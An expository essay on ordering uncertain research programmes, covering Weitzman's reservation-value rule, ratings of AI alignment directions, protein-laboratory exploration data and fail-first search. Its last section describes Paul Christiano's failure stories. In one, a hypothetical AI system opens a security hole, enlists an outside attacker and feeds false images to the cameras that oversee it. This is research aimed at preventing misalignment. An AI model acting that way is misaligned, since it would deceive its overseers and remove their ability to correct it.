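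His solution gives each programme a reservation value, which is the sure reward that would make a researcher indifferent between taking it and trying the programme. The researcher starts with the programme with the highest reservation value, then tries the next highest, and stops once the best result so far is worth more than every untried programme's reservation value. Each value depends only on the programme's own prize, cost and chances, so a researcher with 20 programmes needs only 20 calculations.

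For an all-or-nothing programme the calculation is short. Let V be the prize, P the chance of success and E the expected cost. A researcher who holds a sure reward z and tries the programme ends up with V if it succeeds and z if it fails, so trying it is worth PV + (1 − P)z − E. Setting this equal to z gives

z = V − E/P.

If all the prizes are equal, the programme with the lowest ratio of cost to chance of success has the highest reservation value. The same ratio rule applies to alternative approaches to one subproblem. Weitzman also related his rule to a problem about gold mines, in which each mine yields a known amount of gold but may break the only digging machine. The best order starts with the mine that offers the most gold per unit of breakdown risk. He noted that the least cost testing sequence problem, which the ratio rule solves, has essentially the same structure.

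### A long shot that should go first

Let programme X be the earlier example with subproblems A, B and C, which has a 36% chance of success and an expected cost of 5.8 months in its best order. Suppose that completing it is worth 40 months of work. Programme Y has a prize of 100, a 10% chance of success and an expected cost of 5. (These programmes have nothing to do with the two approaches to B that were also labelled X and Y.)

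| | Programme X | Programme Y |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 40 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 36% | 10% |
| Expected cost | 5.8 | 5 |
| Expected profit if tried alone | 8.6 | 5 |
| Reservation value | 23.9 | 50 |

The team should try Y first, even though X has the higher expected profit. If Y succeeds, the team wins 100 and has no reason to try X. If Y fails, the team tries X, so the plan is worth 5 + 0.9 × 8.6 = 12.74. The best plan that starts with X is worth 12.16. Under that plan, the team tries Y even if X succeeds, because X's prize of 40 is below Y's reservation value of 50.

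Both plans have the same chances of winning the same prizes. The difference of 0.58 comes from the 10% chance that Y succeeds, which saves the team 5.8 months of work on X. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* likewise explains a similar pair of boxes by noting that if the long shot is the best next step whatever the safer box contains, the searcher may as well open the long shot first.

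Weitzman's example compares two ways of making a product more cheaply. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, it is better to start with omega, because its reservation value is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and is worth 55.5 on its own compared with 19.7 for omega.

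A programme's place in the order is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters. Losing the option to try X would leave the team 7.74 worse off, whereas losing Y would leave it only 4.14 worse off. A funder who can pay for only one should choose X, even though a team that can afford both should begin with Y.

Changing the value of a programme's poor outcomes doesn't affect the order as long as they stay below its reservation value, because the only reason to try a programme now rather than later is that it might produce something good enough to end the search. If a failed attempt at Y still produced a result worth 20, which the team could take if it found nothing better, Y would be more valuable but its reservation value would still be 50.

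Long shots are also the programmes whose chances are hardest to estimate. Starting with Y is best only if its chance of success is above about 6.6%, and few researchers can reliably tell 5% from 10%. The loss from a wrong choice is modest in this case. If the true chance is 5%, a team that starts with Y loses 0.43 compared with the best plan, slightly less than it gains from starting with Y when the chance is 10%.

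### How solved parts raise a programme's value

A programme's reservation value rises each time the team solves one of its parts. Once the team has solved C, programme X has a 45% chance of success and an expected remaining cost of 6, so its reservation value is 40 − 6/0.45 = 26.7. Solving B raises it to 33.3, and then solving A raises it to the full 40.

This happens in every all-needed project. Suppose the next part costs c and succeeds with chance p, and the parts after it have expected cost E′ and overall chance P′. The quantity subtracted from the prize is then

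(c + pE′)/(pP′) = c/(pP′) + E′/P′.

After a success, only the second term remains, so a team that was right to start such a programme has no reason to switch to another unless the alternatives have improved. The programme is now more attractive because less work remains and the chance of finishing is higher, not because money has already been spent on it.

Other kinds of news can lower a programme's value. If one approach to a subproblem fails and a worse one remains, or if months pass without a result that should have come quickly, another programme may become the better choice before the team would give up the current one altogether.

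The order of the subproblems also affects the comparison between programmes. If the team worked on X in the order A, B, C, the expected cost would be 9.15 and the reservation value only 14.6. A rival programme with a value of 20 would then seem better than X, although X has a value of 23.9 when its subproblems are better ordered. The good pilot study for B, with no false rejections, raises X's value from 23.9 to 27.0.

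### Where the rule fails

Weitzman warned that his rule depends on the model's simplifying assumptions more than one might suppose. He offered it as a rough guide to planning and a way to screen projects before investing in them.

The rule assumes, among other things, that a result in one programme gives no information about the others. Suppose programmes J and K both depend on the same unproven hypothesis, which has a 50% chance of being true. Both will work if it is true and fail if it is false. J costs 1 and has a prize of 10, while K costs 10 and has a prize of 40. Their reservation values are 8 and 20, so the rule puts K first, for an expected profit of 10. Starting with J gives an expected profit of 14, because if J fails, the searcher can skip K and save its cost. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should start with an option whose result is informative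 about many others, but he saw no simple way to turn this into a rule.

The rule also assumes that one person or team tries one programme at a time. If several groups apply it separately to the same estimates, they will all begin with the same programme. If one funder pays for several programmes at once, the order no longer matters, and the funder should judge each programme by how much it adds to the best result of the portfolio. A second programme just like X is worth 8.6 by itself but adds only 2.5 to a portfolio that already contains X and Y, because its prize is useful only if both others fail.

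A portfolio is worse when its programmes rely on the same unproven assumption, because they tend to fail together. A team working in sequence can use an early failure to avoid later work, but a funder who has started all the programmes at once cannot.

With a deadline, the team may have time for only some of the programmes. Weitzman's rule gives the best order for any chosen set, but it doesn't show which programmes to include. A team with time for only one should choose X. More generally, Weitzman expected a binding time limit to favour less risky options.

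A further assumption is that only the best result counts. Research results often add up instead, as when two partial safeguards each prevent some accidents. If the prizes of X and Y add up, the two programmes are worth 13.6 in either order, and the team should try every programme with a positive expected profit. If time is short, it should compare programmes by expected profit per month of work, which is about 1.5 for X and 1 for Y.

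In *A More General Pandora Rule?*, Olszewski and Weber asked whether a broader version of the rule could handle payoffs that depend on every result found. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, a natural extension of the rule is best for all costs and chances only if the problem can be rewritten as Weitzman's. This is possible when each result has its own value and the best one also earns a bonus. The researcher then subtracts each result's own value from the cost of seeking it, as with subproblems whose solutions are useful on their own, and applies the ordinary rule to the bonus.

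*Pandoras box* drops a different assumption, that an option must be inspected before it can be taken. Ranking the options by values calculated separately for each one is then not always best. This matters when a firm could adopt a process without studying it, but much less when the payoff exists only after the research is done.

### When one result changes the other questions

Weitzman's searcher faces a fixed set of boxes, but in science a discovery changes which questions are worth asking next and how hard they are. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2024) presents an economic model of this effect.

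They placed all possible questions along a line and assumed that nearby questions tend to have similar answers, so people can use known answers to guess the answers to nearby questions. Beyond the last known answer, the uncertainty of a guess grows in proportion to the distance from that answer. Between two known answers, the uncertainty is lower because both inform the guess. People act on a guess only if its uncertainty is below some limit, and the distance beyond the last known answer at which uncertainty reaches that limit can serve as the unit of distance.

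A discovery very close to existing knowledge adds little, because people could already guess the answer. One very far away is also of limited use, because guesses about the questions in between remain poor. The immediate benefit of going beyond the frontier is greatest at a distance of 3 units, where it equals 1.5. Research is also harder when the initial guess is less certain, so researchers who are rewarded only for the immediate benefit choose questions between 2 and 3 units away, and sometimes fail.

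Carnehl and Schneider then considered a funder who can direct one researcher to attempt a "moonshot", a question more than 3 units away. A discovery 6 units away is worth only about 1.15 at first, but it lets the next researcher work on the question halfway between it and the old frontier. Because that question has known answers on both sides, it is half as uncertain as one 3 units beyond the frontier. If the second researcher succeeds, the two discoveries are together worth 3. In the example without a moonshot, the funder's researcher moves 3 units and the next moves about 2.1, and their discoveries are together worth about 2.9. The second researcher is also more likely to succeed after the moonshot.

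In Weitzman's model, a long shot comes early because success would make the remaining work unnecessary. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, the remaining work is still necessary, but success makes it easier and more valuable. They found that a moonshot is worthwhile only if the funder is patient enough and research costs are neither very low nor very high. They also found that a funder who can intervene only rarely should, under favourable conditions, fill the gap left by an earlier moonshot before starting another.

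Gans (2026) simplified the model in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* and found that if research costs nothing and there are two periods, an ideal planner never researches a question far from existing knowledge and then returns to fill the gap. This agrees with the original result for costless research. The case for moonshots therefore depends on the costs that hold ordinary researchers back, so a funder who could remove those costs directly would have less need for moonshots.

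To apply the model, a funder needs some idea of how far one question is from another. Carnehl and Schneider assume that questions lie on a line, which makes the distances clear, but a funder comparing a new theory of machine learning with a new way of testing chatbots has no such measure.

### How alignment researchers rank directions

People who rank directions in AI alignment often score each one on importance, neglectedness (how little work others are doing on it) and tractability, and seldom estimate its prize, cost and chance of success separately. Neglectedness matters because the first researcher on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. Cotton-Barratt's model gives one reason. It spreads a problem's possible difficulty evenly over orders of magnitude, so each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success, and each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

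In a series of posts on what they called pragmatic AI safety, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and a co-author used dots to score research directions on importance, neglectedness and tractability. They listed four directions under alignment: making AI systems averse to gaining unnecessary power, making them honest, having them make moral decisions, and using them for research in moral philosophy. All four received three dots for importance and three for neglectedness. For tractability, moral philosophy received one dot and the others received two each.

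Their comments are more informative than the dots. Power-averseness offered plenty of easy early progress because almost nobody had worked on it, but it relied on a less developed area of machine learning. They also noted the objection that nothing can overcome an advanced system's incentive to seek power. Its two dots therefore reflect both the easy early progress and the possibility that the problem can't be solved. On honesty, they reported early progress but noted that existing tools were fragile and that future systems might learn to evade them.

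Another researcher, Andrew Critch, gave ten research areas scores out of ten for how much they would help to prevent catastrophes comparable to human extinction, how much a researcher would learn from them, and how neglected they were. He scored neglect for 2015, 2020 and, as a forecast, 2030, based on how much technical progress was still needed rather than how many people were working on an area. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and didn't rate tractability. Critch gave interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, 8 for helpfulness. He gave 1 to making systems robust to unfamiliar conditions, because he expected progress to be used mostly to deploy more AI more quickly and thought that researchers in the area rarely reflected on society and human values.

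O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, collected judgements from more people. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security. The 53 who did so, between December 2024 and March 2025, rated only the areas they knew. For each area, they marked from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that resolving its core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI and, separately, that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score they called promise.

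| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Tests of weapons-related abilities (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.9 |
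| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal to train increasingly capable systems by having weaker systems help break hard tasks into simpler ones. Both did much worse than the leading areas, mainly because of their lower tractability.

The exact ranking is fragile because only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it 4 instead of 5, it would have fallen to third place. O'Brien and colleagues advised readers to treat the results as directional. They also recommended grants of up to two years for evaluations and oversight tools, and grants of two to five years for larger security projects. This partly protects important areas that would otherwise rank lower under a two-year test of tractability.

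*Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from the AI company Anthropic, does not rank the problems it lists. Anthropic asked members of its alignment team to describe problems they thought important, sorted the answers into categories such as evaluation, oversight and robustness, and called the result a "tasting menu". The list is not meant to be complete, and it includes many problems that Anthropic would like others to work on because it lacks the capacity. A researcher can use it to find ideas, but it gives a funder little help in choosing between them.

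### What one tractability score hides

Suppose three directions each require up to 12 months, have a 24% chance of success and offer a prize of 60. An expert asked only how likely they are to succeed would give them the same score, even though they differ in when the uncertainty is resolved.

| Steps, in the order the work requires | Expected months | Expected profit | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
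| One month with a 24% chance, then 11 months of sure work | 3.6 | 10.8 | 44.8 |
| Four steps of three months, each with a 70% chance | 7.6 | 6.8 | 28.4 |
| 11 months of sure work, then one month with a 24% chance | 12.0 | 2.4 | 10.0 |

Programme X has a reservation value of 23.9, so it belongs after the first two directions and before the third. Even a perfectly accurate single score can't show this.

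A score based on early progress can reverse the ranking. The third direction is the worst of the three, but it is certain to make measurable progress for 11 months. The tractability question in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues has this weakness because it is about advances within two years, while the importance question is about the benefit of resolving the core challenges. Multiplying the answers gives a sensible estimate of expected value only if early advances are a good guide to the chance of eventually resolving those challenges.

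Monitoring a model's internal activity is an example of such a chain. Anthropic suggests training simple detectors to recognise signs of unwanted behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Researchers may have no real examples of the behaviour, so they would have to produce artificial ones, train a detector on them and check that it also works on the model's own bad outputs. Anthropic reports early signs of success but sees a substantial risk that detectors will fail when conditions change. A high tractability score could mean that the first detectors are easy to build or that detectors will keep working in real use, and only the second would justify relying on them.

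Small errors in the estimate for each step also multiply. With four steps, an expert who believes each has an 80% chance of success should give the whole direction a 41% chance, while one who believes each has a 60% chance should give it 13%. If experts disagree about one step that a team could test in a month, testing it is probably a better use of money than another round of scoring.

The five-point scale also hides large differences. One direction might be 50 times as likely to succeed as another, but its tractability score can be at most five times as high. The same limit applies to importance, so the scale can't represent a very small chance of a very large prize, which is the combination that makes Weitzman's long shots attractive.

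Finally, scoring areas separately leaves out how they depend on one another. Nine of the survey's 15 highest-ranked areas concern evaluation, detection or monitoring. A test that finds a dangerous tendency reduces harm only if developers can then correct it, contain the system or decide not to use the system. A funder who chose only from the top of the list could fund several ways to detect problems and too little work on responding to them.

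## Evidence from laboratories, industry and computer search

To find out whether testing uncertain work early saves effort, a researcher needs records of what a laboratory could have worked on, what it chose and how each attempt ended. Few laboratories keep them. Those in the Protein Structure Initiative, a $1.3 billion programme that ran from 2000 to 2015, did so because their funder, the US National Institutes of Health, required them to log their attempts in a public database.

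*Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025) used the database to study how the laboratories chose their projects. Each project aimed to find one protein's three-dimensional structure, which can help drug designers. Each attempt, or trial, goes through several stages in a fixed order, including producing the protein, purifying it and growing crystals. If any stage fails, the trial ends and the next one starts from the beginning. The database contains 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins, and about 98% of the trials failed.

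Four large laboratories ran 85% of the trials. From 2005 they typically tried many proteins once each, then ran more trials on those that seemed important or promising. Across the whole programme, 71% of proteins received a single trial and fewer than 4% received more than ten.

The study is therefore about which project to try next. It can't show whether a laboratory should test the riskiest part of a project first, because the laboratory has to produce a protein before purifying it.

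### Choosing between a familiar protein and a new one

Zhuo's 2023 slides, *Exploit or Explore?*, describe a choice that the laboratory in New Jersey faced on 30 May 2009. It had failed eight times to find the structure of a human protein that helps repair DNA, and could either try again or make a first attempt at a bacterial enzyme. Zhuo's reconstruction of the laboratory's predictions gave the human protein a 6.9% chance of success on the next trial and the enzyme 0.12%.

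If the two structures are equally valuable, a laboratory that always picks the trial with the best immediate prospects would choose the human protein. A laboratory that explores will sometimes choose a project it knows little about, because the result may reveal a better opportunity. In a 2022 paper, also titled *Exploit or Explore?*, Zhuo modelled this by scoring each possible trial as its expected immediate reward plus a bonus of √(θ/j), where j is 1 for a protein's first trial, 2 for its second and so on, and θ measures how much the laboratory values exploration. A further term lowers the score of projects the laboratory has not tried for a long time.

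The human protein's next trial would be its ninth, so its bonus is a third of the enzyme's. If we ignore the term for old projects, the laboratory should choose the enzyme when it values the bonus for a first trial at more than about a tenth of a finished structure.

A score of this kind predicted the laboratories' choices well. In the 2025 version of the study, Zhuo fitted a similar model to the early years of each phase of the programme and tested it on later years. On average, it gave a probability of 73–87% to the trials the laboratories ran and less than 1% to those they didn't. The laboratories also told Zhuo that they made decisions in broadly this way. Neither fact shows that they chose well, so Zhuo simulated what would have happened under other policies.

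### Simulated laboratories that never explored

On each simulated day, a simulated laboratory runs as many trials as the real one ran on that date and assigns them to the projects with the highest scores. A separate statistical model, which Zhuo trained on the full record, supplies each trial's chance of success. The simulated laboratory adds the results to its own record and periodically updates its predictions.

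In the 2022 simulations, laboratories that never explored attempted 82% fewer proteins, published 51% fewer structures and received 57% fewer citations than those that followed the fitted model. At one laboratory, the policy without exploration did as well as the fitted model in 2005, the first simulated year. Output then fell steadily as the laboratory used up the projects already known to be promising. When Zhuo simulated the fitted model, output came within 10% of the real figure at every laboratory, so the estimated loss is much larger than the simulation's known error.

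Some of that loss may have nothing to do with exploration, because Zhuo simulated a laboratory that doesn't explore by removing both the bonus and the term that lowers the score of old projects. The simulated laboratories may have wasted some trials by returning to projects that the real ones had good reason to leave alone. The alternative policy is also extreme, since it never runs a trial to learn something. A large loss from giving up exploration altogether is no evidence that the laboratories should have explored more than they did.

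Zhuo estimated that exploration was worth at least $650–720 million. To get this figure, Zhuo applied the percentage losses to the programme's $1.3 billion budget, assuming that the research was worth at least what it cost.

The 2025 simulations instead award points for each structure based on how much the laboratory seems to have valued its characteristics, such as novelty and medical importance. Zhuo inferred those values from the laboratory's choices.

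| Laboratory | Points with the fitted model | Points without exploration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1,803,448 | 2,245,884 | +25% |
| Illinois | 142,065 | 40,729 | −71% |
| New Jersey | 80,182 | 28,395 | −65% |
| New York | 60,405 | −1,932 | below zero |

Zhuo writes that policies without exploration consistently did worse across all the laboratories. At the California laboratory, though, one such policy beat the fitted model by about 25%. The only policy that did better there, trying every project before committing to the best ones, beat the model by 28%.

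The scoring probably explains much of the California result. Zhuo estimated the value of each characteristic separately for 2005–2008 and 2009–2015. For the California laboratory, a novel structure earned about 2,020 points in the earlier period and lost about 112 in the later one, before adjusting for the structure's other characteristics. More than 95% of the laboratory's structures were novel, so its total depends almost entirely on its output in the first four years. A laboratory that never explores does best at the start, before it runs out of promising projects, and this score gives almost no weight to the later years, a weakness the 28% gain shares.

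The losses in Illinois and New Jersey are better evidence that exploration helped. The simulation of the fitted model gave Illinois 17% more points than the laboratory earned, but that error is much smaller than the 71% loss. For New Jersey, the simulated and real totals are almost equal. The New York figures are less reliable because more than half of the trials that produced structures there have missing dates or dates in an impossible order.

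### Finding easy proteins or making better predictions

A laboratory that tries many proteins will come across some easy ones. It can also use the results to predict which other proteins are likely to work. The simulations suggest that finding easy proteins mattered much more than making these predictions.

In the 2023 slides, Zhuo simulated laboratories that explored but did not use machine learning to update their predictions. These laboratories produced 7% fewer structures and received 9% fewer citations. Because giving up exploration reduced output by 51%, better predictions probably account for only a small part of the benefit of exploring.

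The predictions were still worth their cost. They were a cheap partial test that let a laboratory estimate a protein's chances from its known properties before starting a trial. The databases and staff for this work cost about $40 million, or 3% of the programme's funding. Spending that money on extra trials with the usual rate of success would have produced only about 3% more structures, less than the 7% the laboratories would have lost without the predictions.

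Zhuo also simulated laboratories that knew every trial's true chance of success, then added random errors to their judgement of each project. The results for Illinois show how the best policy depends on the size of those errors, measured as a multiple of the random error in the fitted model.

| Size of error | Points without exploration | Points with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 271,166 | 175,215 |
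| 0.3 | 232,669 | 169,961 |
| 0.5 | 152,950 | 166,883 |
| 0.7 | 106,942 | 166,671 |

When its estimates are accurate, the Illinois laboratory should run the trials with the highest expected reward, and exploring instead lowers its score by about a third. When the errors are large, the laboratory keeps choosing projects it has overrated under that policy, and exploring scores higher. The results for New Jersey and New York follow the same pattern. In California, the two policies score about the same however large the errors are.

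Zhuo did not update the simulated laboratories' estimates after each result in this exercise, so exploring must have helped by spreading trials over more projects. A team that can't judge its options well may have good reason to try several of them briefly, even if it learns nothing about the others from one result.

That is evidence about alternatives, not about all-needed projects, in which early trials help only by revealing a part that can't be solved.

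### Why the trials can't test the ratio rule

Of the eight failed trials of the human protein, two failed at production, three of the remaining six at purification, and all of the last three at crystallisation. Eight trials are too few to give reliable rates, but they suggest that crystallisation was the riskiest stage for this protein. Because the stages had a fixed order, the laboratory could learn about crystallisation only after completing the earlier stages again.

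If the stages could be done in any order, applying the ratio rule would require the cost of each stage as well as its chance of failure. The programme didn't record what a trial cost, and Zhuo assumed that all trials within a laboratory cost about the same. The simulations therefore count a failure at production the same as a failure at crystallisation, although a trial that fails at production takes less work.

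Differences between the laboratories suggest that the number of trials is a poor measure of effort. The California laboratory ran about 250 trials for each structure it found, while the Illinois laboratory ran about 72. But total funding per structure was fairly similar, at about $117,000 in California and $99,000 in Illinois (in 2015 dollars), so California's funding per trial was about a third of Illinois's. California's trials may have been cheaper or have failed earlier, or the two laboratories may have recorded trials differently.

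The database records how long each stage lasted and whether it succeeded. Someone could use those records to estimate how much a laboratory would save by running a cheap test for crystallisation before producing the protein. Zhuo did not attempt this, and left out the possibility of stopping a trial partway through for strategic reasons. Only 15% of trials have a recorded reason for ending, and most of those reasons are technical failures.

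### What happens to projects that stop early

When a team stops a project early, it can estimate how much money it saved, but it has no record of whether the project would have succeeded.

The protein programme has this problem even though every assigned protein had at least one trial. Most had only one, and a single failure is such weak evidence that the records are very little help in estimating how many proteins the laboratories could have solved with more work.

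The laboratories kept unsolved proteins on their lists and occasionally returned to one years later. Those later trials can reveal some mistaken judgements, but the laboratories didn't choose which proteins to retry at random. If researchers returned to proteins that looked promising for reasons not recorded in the database, the proteins they left alone were probably harder than they appear in the data. The chances of success in Zhuo's simulations come from a model trained on the same trials. Zhuo adjusted the model to reduce this bias but acknowledged that no model was likely to capture the true chances fully.

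Industrial projects can be even harder to judge, because a company that drops a product may never return to it. Drug developers use cheap early trials to eliminate weak candidates, an approach known as "quick win, fast fail". A company could correctly report lower spending and a higher rate of success in later trials even if the early trials had rejected many drugs that worked.

Suppose a company has 100 candidate drugs, of which 20 would work. Fully developing a drug costs 100, and a working drug is worth 1,000. The company can develop them all or first screen them with one of two tests, each costing 1 per drug. The careful test rejects 60 of the 80 drugs that don't work and none of the 20 that do. The harsh test rejects 72 of the drugs that don't work and 10 that do.

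| | No test | Careful test | Harsh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs developed | 100 | 40 | 18 |
| Working drugs found | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Success rate in development | 20% | 50% | 56% |
| Total cost | 10,000 | 4,100 | 1,900 |
| Cost per working drug | 500 | 205 | 190 |
| Profit | 10,000 | 15,900 | 8,100 |

The harsh test gives the best success rate, the lowest total cost and the lowest cost per working drug. It also gives the lowest profit, lower even than using no test. The company can't tell that it rejected ten working drugs, so the harsh test looks best in its records. As with the pilot studies, the harsh test would be the best choice only if the company could easily replace the drugs it rejected.

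A company could look for false rejections by developing a random sample of the drugs that its test rejected. With the harsh test, a sample of 20 of the 82 rejected drugs would have a 95% chance of including at least one that works. Developing the sample would cost 2,000, which is more than the company spent on everything else. A company can afford such a check mainly when the next stage is cheap, or when it can learn the answer from a competitor that continued with a similar drug.

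The sample has to be random. If managers choose which rejected projects to revive, they will probably pick the ones they still believe in, and a high success rate among those would exaggerate how often the test is wrong. A low success rate among projects that managers had already severely underfunded would make the test seem wrong less often than it is.

### Failing first in computer search

Computer scientists can avoid this difficulty by running a program on the same problem several times, with a different order each time, and counting the steps. The program can also search every possibility, and if it then finds no solution, this proves that none exists.

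In 1980 the computer scientists Haralick and Elliott proposed that a search program should first try where it is most likely to fail. A typical problem for such a program is to give every exam a time slot without clashes. The program places one exam at a time and goes back when it reaches a dead end. A common way to apply the principle is to choose the exam with the fewest slots left as the next one to place.

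Placing the most difficult exam first can greatly shorten the search. Suppose one exam has two possible slots, and both clash with an event that can't move. Three other exams have ten slots each and never clash with one another. A simple program that places those three first will make 3,110 placements before it proves that no timetable exists, but only two if it starts with the difficult exam.

Smith and Grant later found that failing earlier did not always reduce the search. An example shows one way this can happen. Exams A and C have two possible slots each, and exam B has ten. Five of B's slots clash with both of A's, the other five clash with both of C's, and there are no other clashes. After each placement, the program checks whether every remaining exam still has a slot.

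Starting with B leads to earlier failures but takes more work. Every placement of B leaves either A or C without a slot, so the program reaches a dead end after a single placement, but it has to try all ten slots. If it starts with A and then places C, it reaches a dead end only after two placements. There are two slots for A and two for C after each of them, so it makes only six placements in total.

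The ratio rule avoids this mistake because it counts all the work needed to find out that something can't be done. For a method with many versions, that includes the work of ruling out every version.

A failure usually proves less in research than in these searches. The program abandons a slot only when it has shown that no timetable can use it, so starting with whatever is most likely to fail can never make it miss a solution. A researcher who abandons a method after a quick failed attempt rarely has proof that the method cannot work.

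## Searching for counterexamples first in theoretical alignment research

A researcher can, however, adopt a standard under which a single failure rules out a method. Paul Christiano, who directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described such a standard in 2021. He wants to train AI systems in a way that avoids what he calls egregious misalignment, in which a system strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes an algorithm and then looks for a failure story, a plausible account of how it could lead to egregious misalignment or become too inefficient to compete with ordinary training. If he finds one, he repairs or replaces the algorithm and starts again.

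Most ideas for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they learn and how they change as they grow. Checking those facts takes experiments, some on systems that don't exist yet. Under Christiano's worst-case standard, each test takes much less work, because inventing one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than predicting how the algorithm will behave in practice. The story can also use a very simple or extreme case, since the algorithm is supposed to work there too.

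A failure story has to be plausible but not likely, so this standard can reject algorithms that would have worked in every system anyone ever builds. As with the flawed pilot studies, accepting that risk is reasonable only for a researcher who can easily think of another algorithm.

### Three proposals and their failure stories

Christiano illustrated the method with three proposals. The simplest is human feedback. Suppose a system watches the world through cameras and controls some machinery. Its developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the developers train another model to predict the ratings. The system then searches for plans whose videos people would rate highly.

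In the failure story, the prediction model learns more about the world than the people who rate its videos know. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model can predict but nobody can see in a video. For example, the system might change configuration files to create a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. It could use this influence to feed false images to the cameras. The false images can look better than any real outcome, so the search chooses that plan. Christiano adds details like these to check that the story is consistent, because a vague story may hide a contradiction.

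His fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Iterated amplification and debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, both work this way. The next failure story applies to all these methods. Suppose training tries out a vast number of models of the physical world on a large collection of videos and keeps one that predicts well. That model can also predict events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer. The search that found it was far more complex than anything an assistant can do while answering a question, and it produced too many intermediate results to store, so nobody can divide it into pieces for assistants to redo or check. Developers who use the model may again approve a plan that hacks the cameras, this time through events they cannot check, and those who refuse to use it lose to competitors who do.

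The debate's weakness is that it relies on assistants to recover what training discovered, so a better format wouldn't help. Imitative generalization therefore changes the training. It searches only among models that people can understand, perhaps with assistants' help, and picks one that people find plausible and can use to predict the videos. They could then use the same model to work out whether someone is hacking the cameras.

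The search fails in a stranger way if the best model describes the world only in terms of atoms and predicts each video by reading it off a simulated computer. Adding facts about how atoms make up people or buildings wouldn't improve the predictions, and each added fact would make the description less probable at the outset. The search would therefore leave out these facts, which people need.

Christiano found that this story contradicted itself, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. When he replaced atoms with other concepts unfamiliar to people, the difficulty returned and he found no contradiction. He concluded that the revised story defeated the most obvious versions of imitative generalization, though not necessarily every version.

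In all three stories, the system knows something that its overseers can't find out. ARC later studied this problem under the name eliciting latent knowledge.

### When the algorithms or the stories run out

Christiano works on several algorithms and several failure stories at once. If he knows of no failure story for a class of algorithms, he tries to find one that applies to the whole class. If he can't, he makes the algorithm more precise, because each added detail makes a failure story easier to find. If a fully precise algorithm still has no failure story, it is time to build it and see how it works in practice.

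He thinks it more likely that all his current algorithms will come to look doomed. The failure stories then become a list of difficulties for the next algorithm to handle. If he can't think of a new algorithm, he goes back to the stories and looks for contradictions. Sometimes he is willing to assume that a possibility won't occur, and he can then discard every story that depends on it. Rechecking the stories, like repeating a pilot study after a rejection, can rescue a good idea that was rejected after a hasty test.

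If the stories survive, he tries to combine them into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. He counts this as a second way for the work to succeed, because the account could show the basic difficulty or which extra facts about real systems a working method would need.

### The odds of success

Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no known failure story. Such a strategy might still fail in a way nobody has thought of.

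Many people told him the task was impossible because any algorithm would surely be egregiously misaligned under some conditions. He agreed that feasibility was one of his biggest concerns, but he had several reasons for optimism. The problem had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and he had made a lot of progress since. He thought people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand clearly why they can't. Modern machine learning relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and also work at large scale, so he thought a good alignment method might be simple too. He also had a strong intuition that people who really understood a training method should be able to stop it from producing a system that deceives them. He called all this a "soup of optimistic intuitions" that could justify a 50% probability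 of success but not confidence.

Even if the search fails, Christiano expects it to identify a hard case, a simple situation in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. Other researchers could then test their own proposals against it. Weitzman thought this kind of benefit could justify trying an option early.

### How far this is a decision model

Like the ratio rule, Christiano's method starts with quick tests that often end in rejection and leaves slow work for later. Suppose that looking for a failure story takes a week and finds one for 90% of proposals, while building and testing an algorithm takes 100 weeks and fails half the time. Looking for a failure story first takes an average of 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 weeks per proposal, while building first takes 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 100.5 weeks.

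Those numbers are only an illustration, because Christiano gave no costs or chances for the parts of his programme. His 25–50% applies to the whole search. The method also has no rule for how long to look for a story before starting to build, which of several stories to examine first, or how many rejected algorithms should end the programme.

He also didn't want to finish the theory before starting experiments. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Experiments might therefore have to replace the theory instead of building on it, which is a reason to do both at once.

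### Objections to the method

The learned models in the stories are often unrealistic. No real neural network predicts videos by simulating every atom, so an algorithm that fails in such a case might do well in practice. Christiano replied that powerful networks will probably do some things that resemble simple reasoning, such as logical deduction. He doubted that a technique could fail on simple reasoning but work on complicated reasoning, since he knew of no proposal that relied on complexity to succeed. He found it more plausible that a technique might work in simple cases and fail in complex ones, and he planned to move on to complex cases after the simple ones.

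Christiano agreed that theory may also miss things experiments would reveal, such as unexpected problems or facts that make alignment easier, and that experiments would have to supply some important numbers. For example, an argument on paper might show that an aligned system needs only a limited amount more resources than an ordinary one, but it matters a great deal whether it needs 1.01 or 101 times as much. He expected the practical work on a good algorithm to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude.

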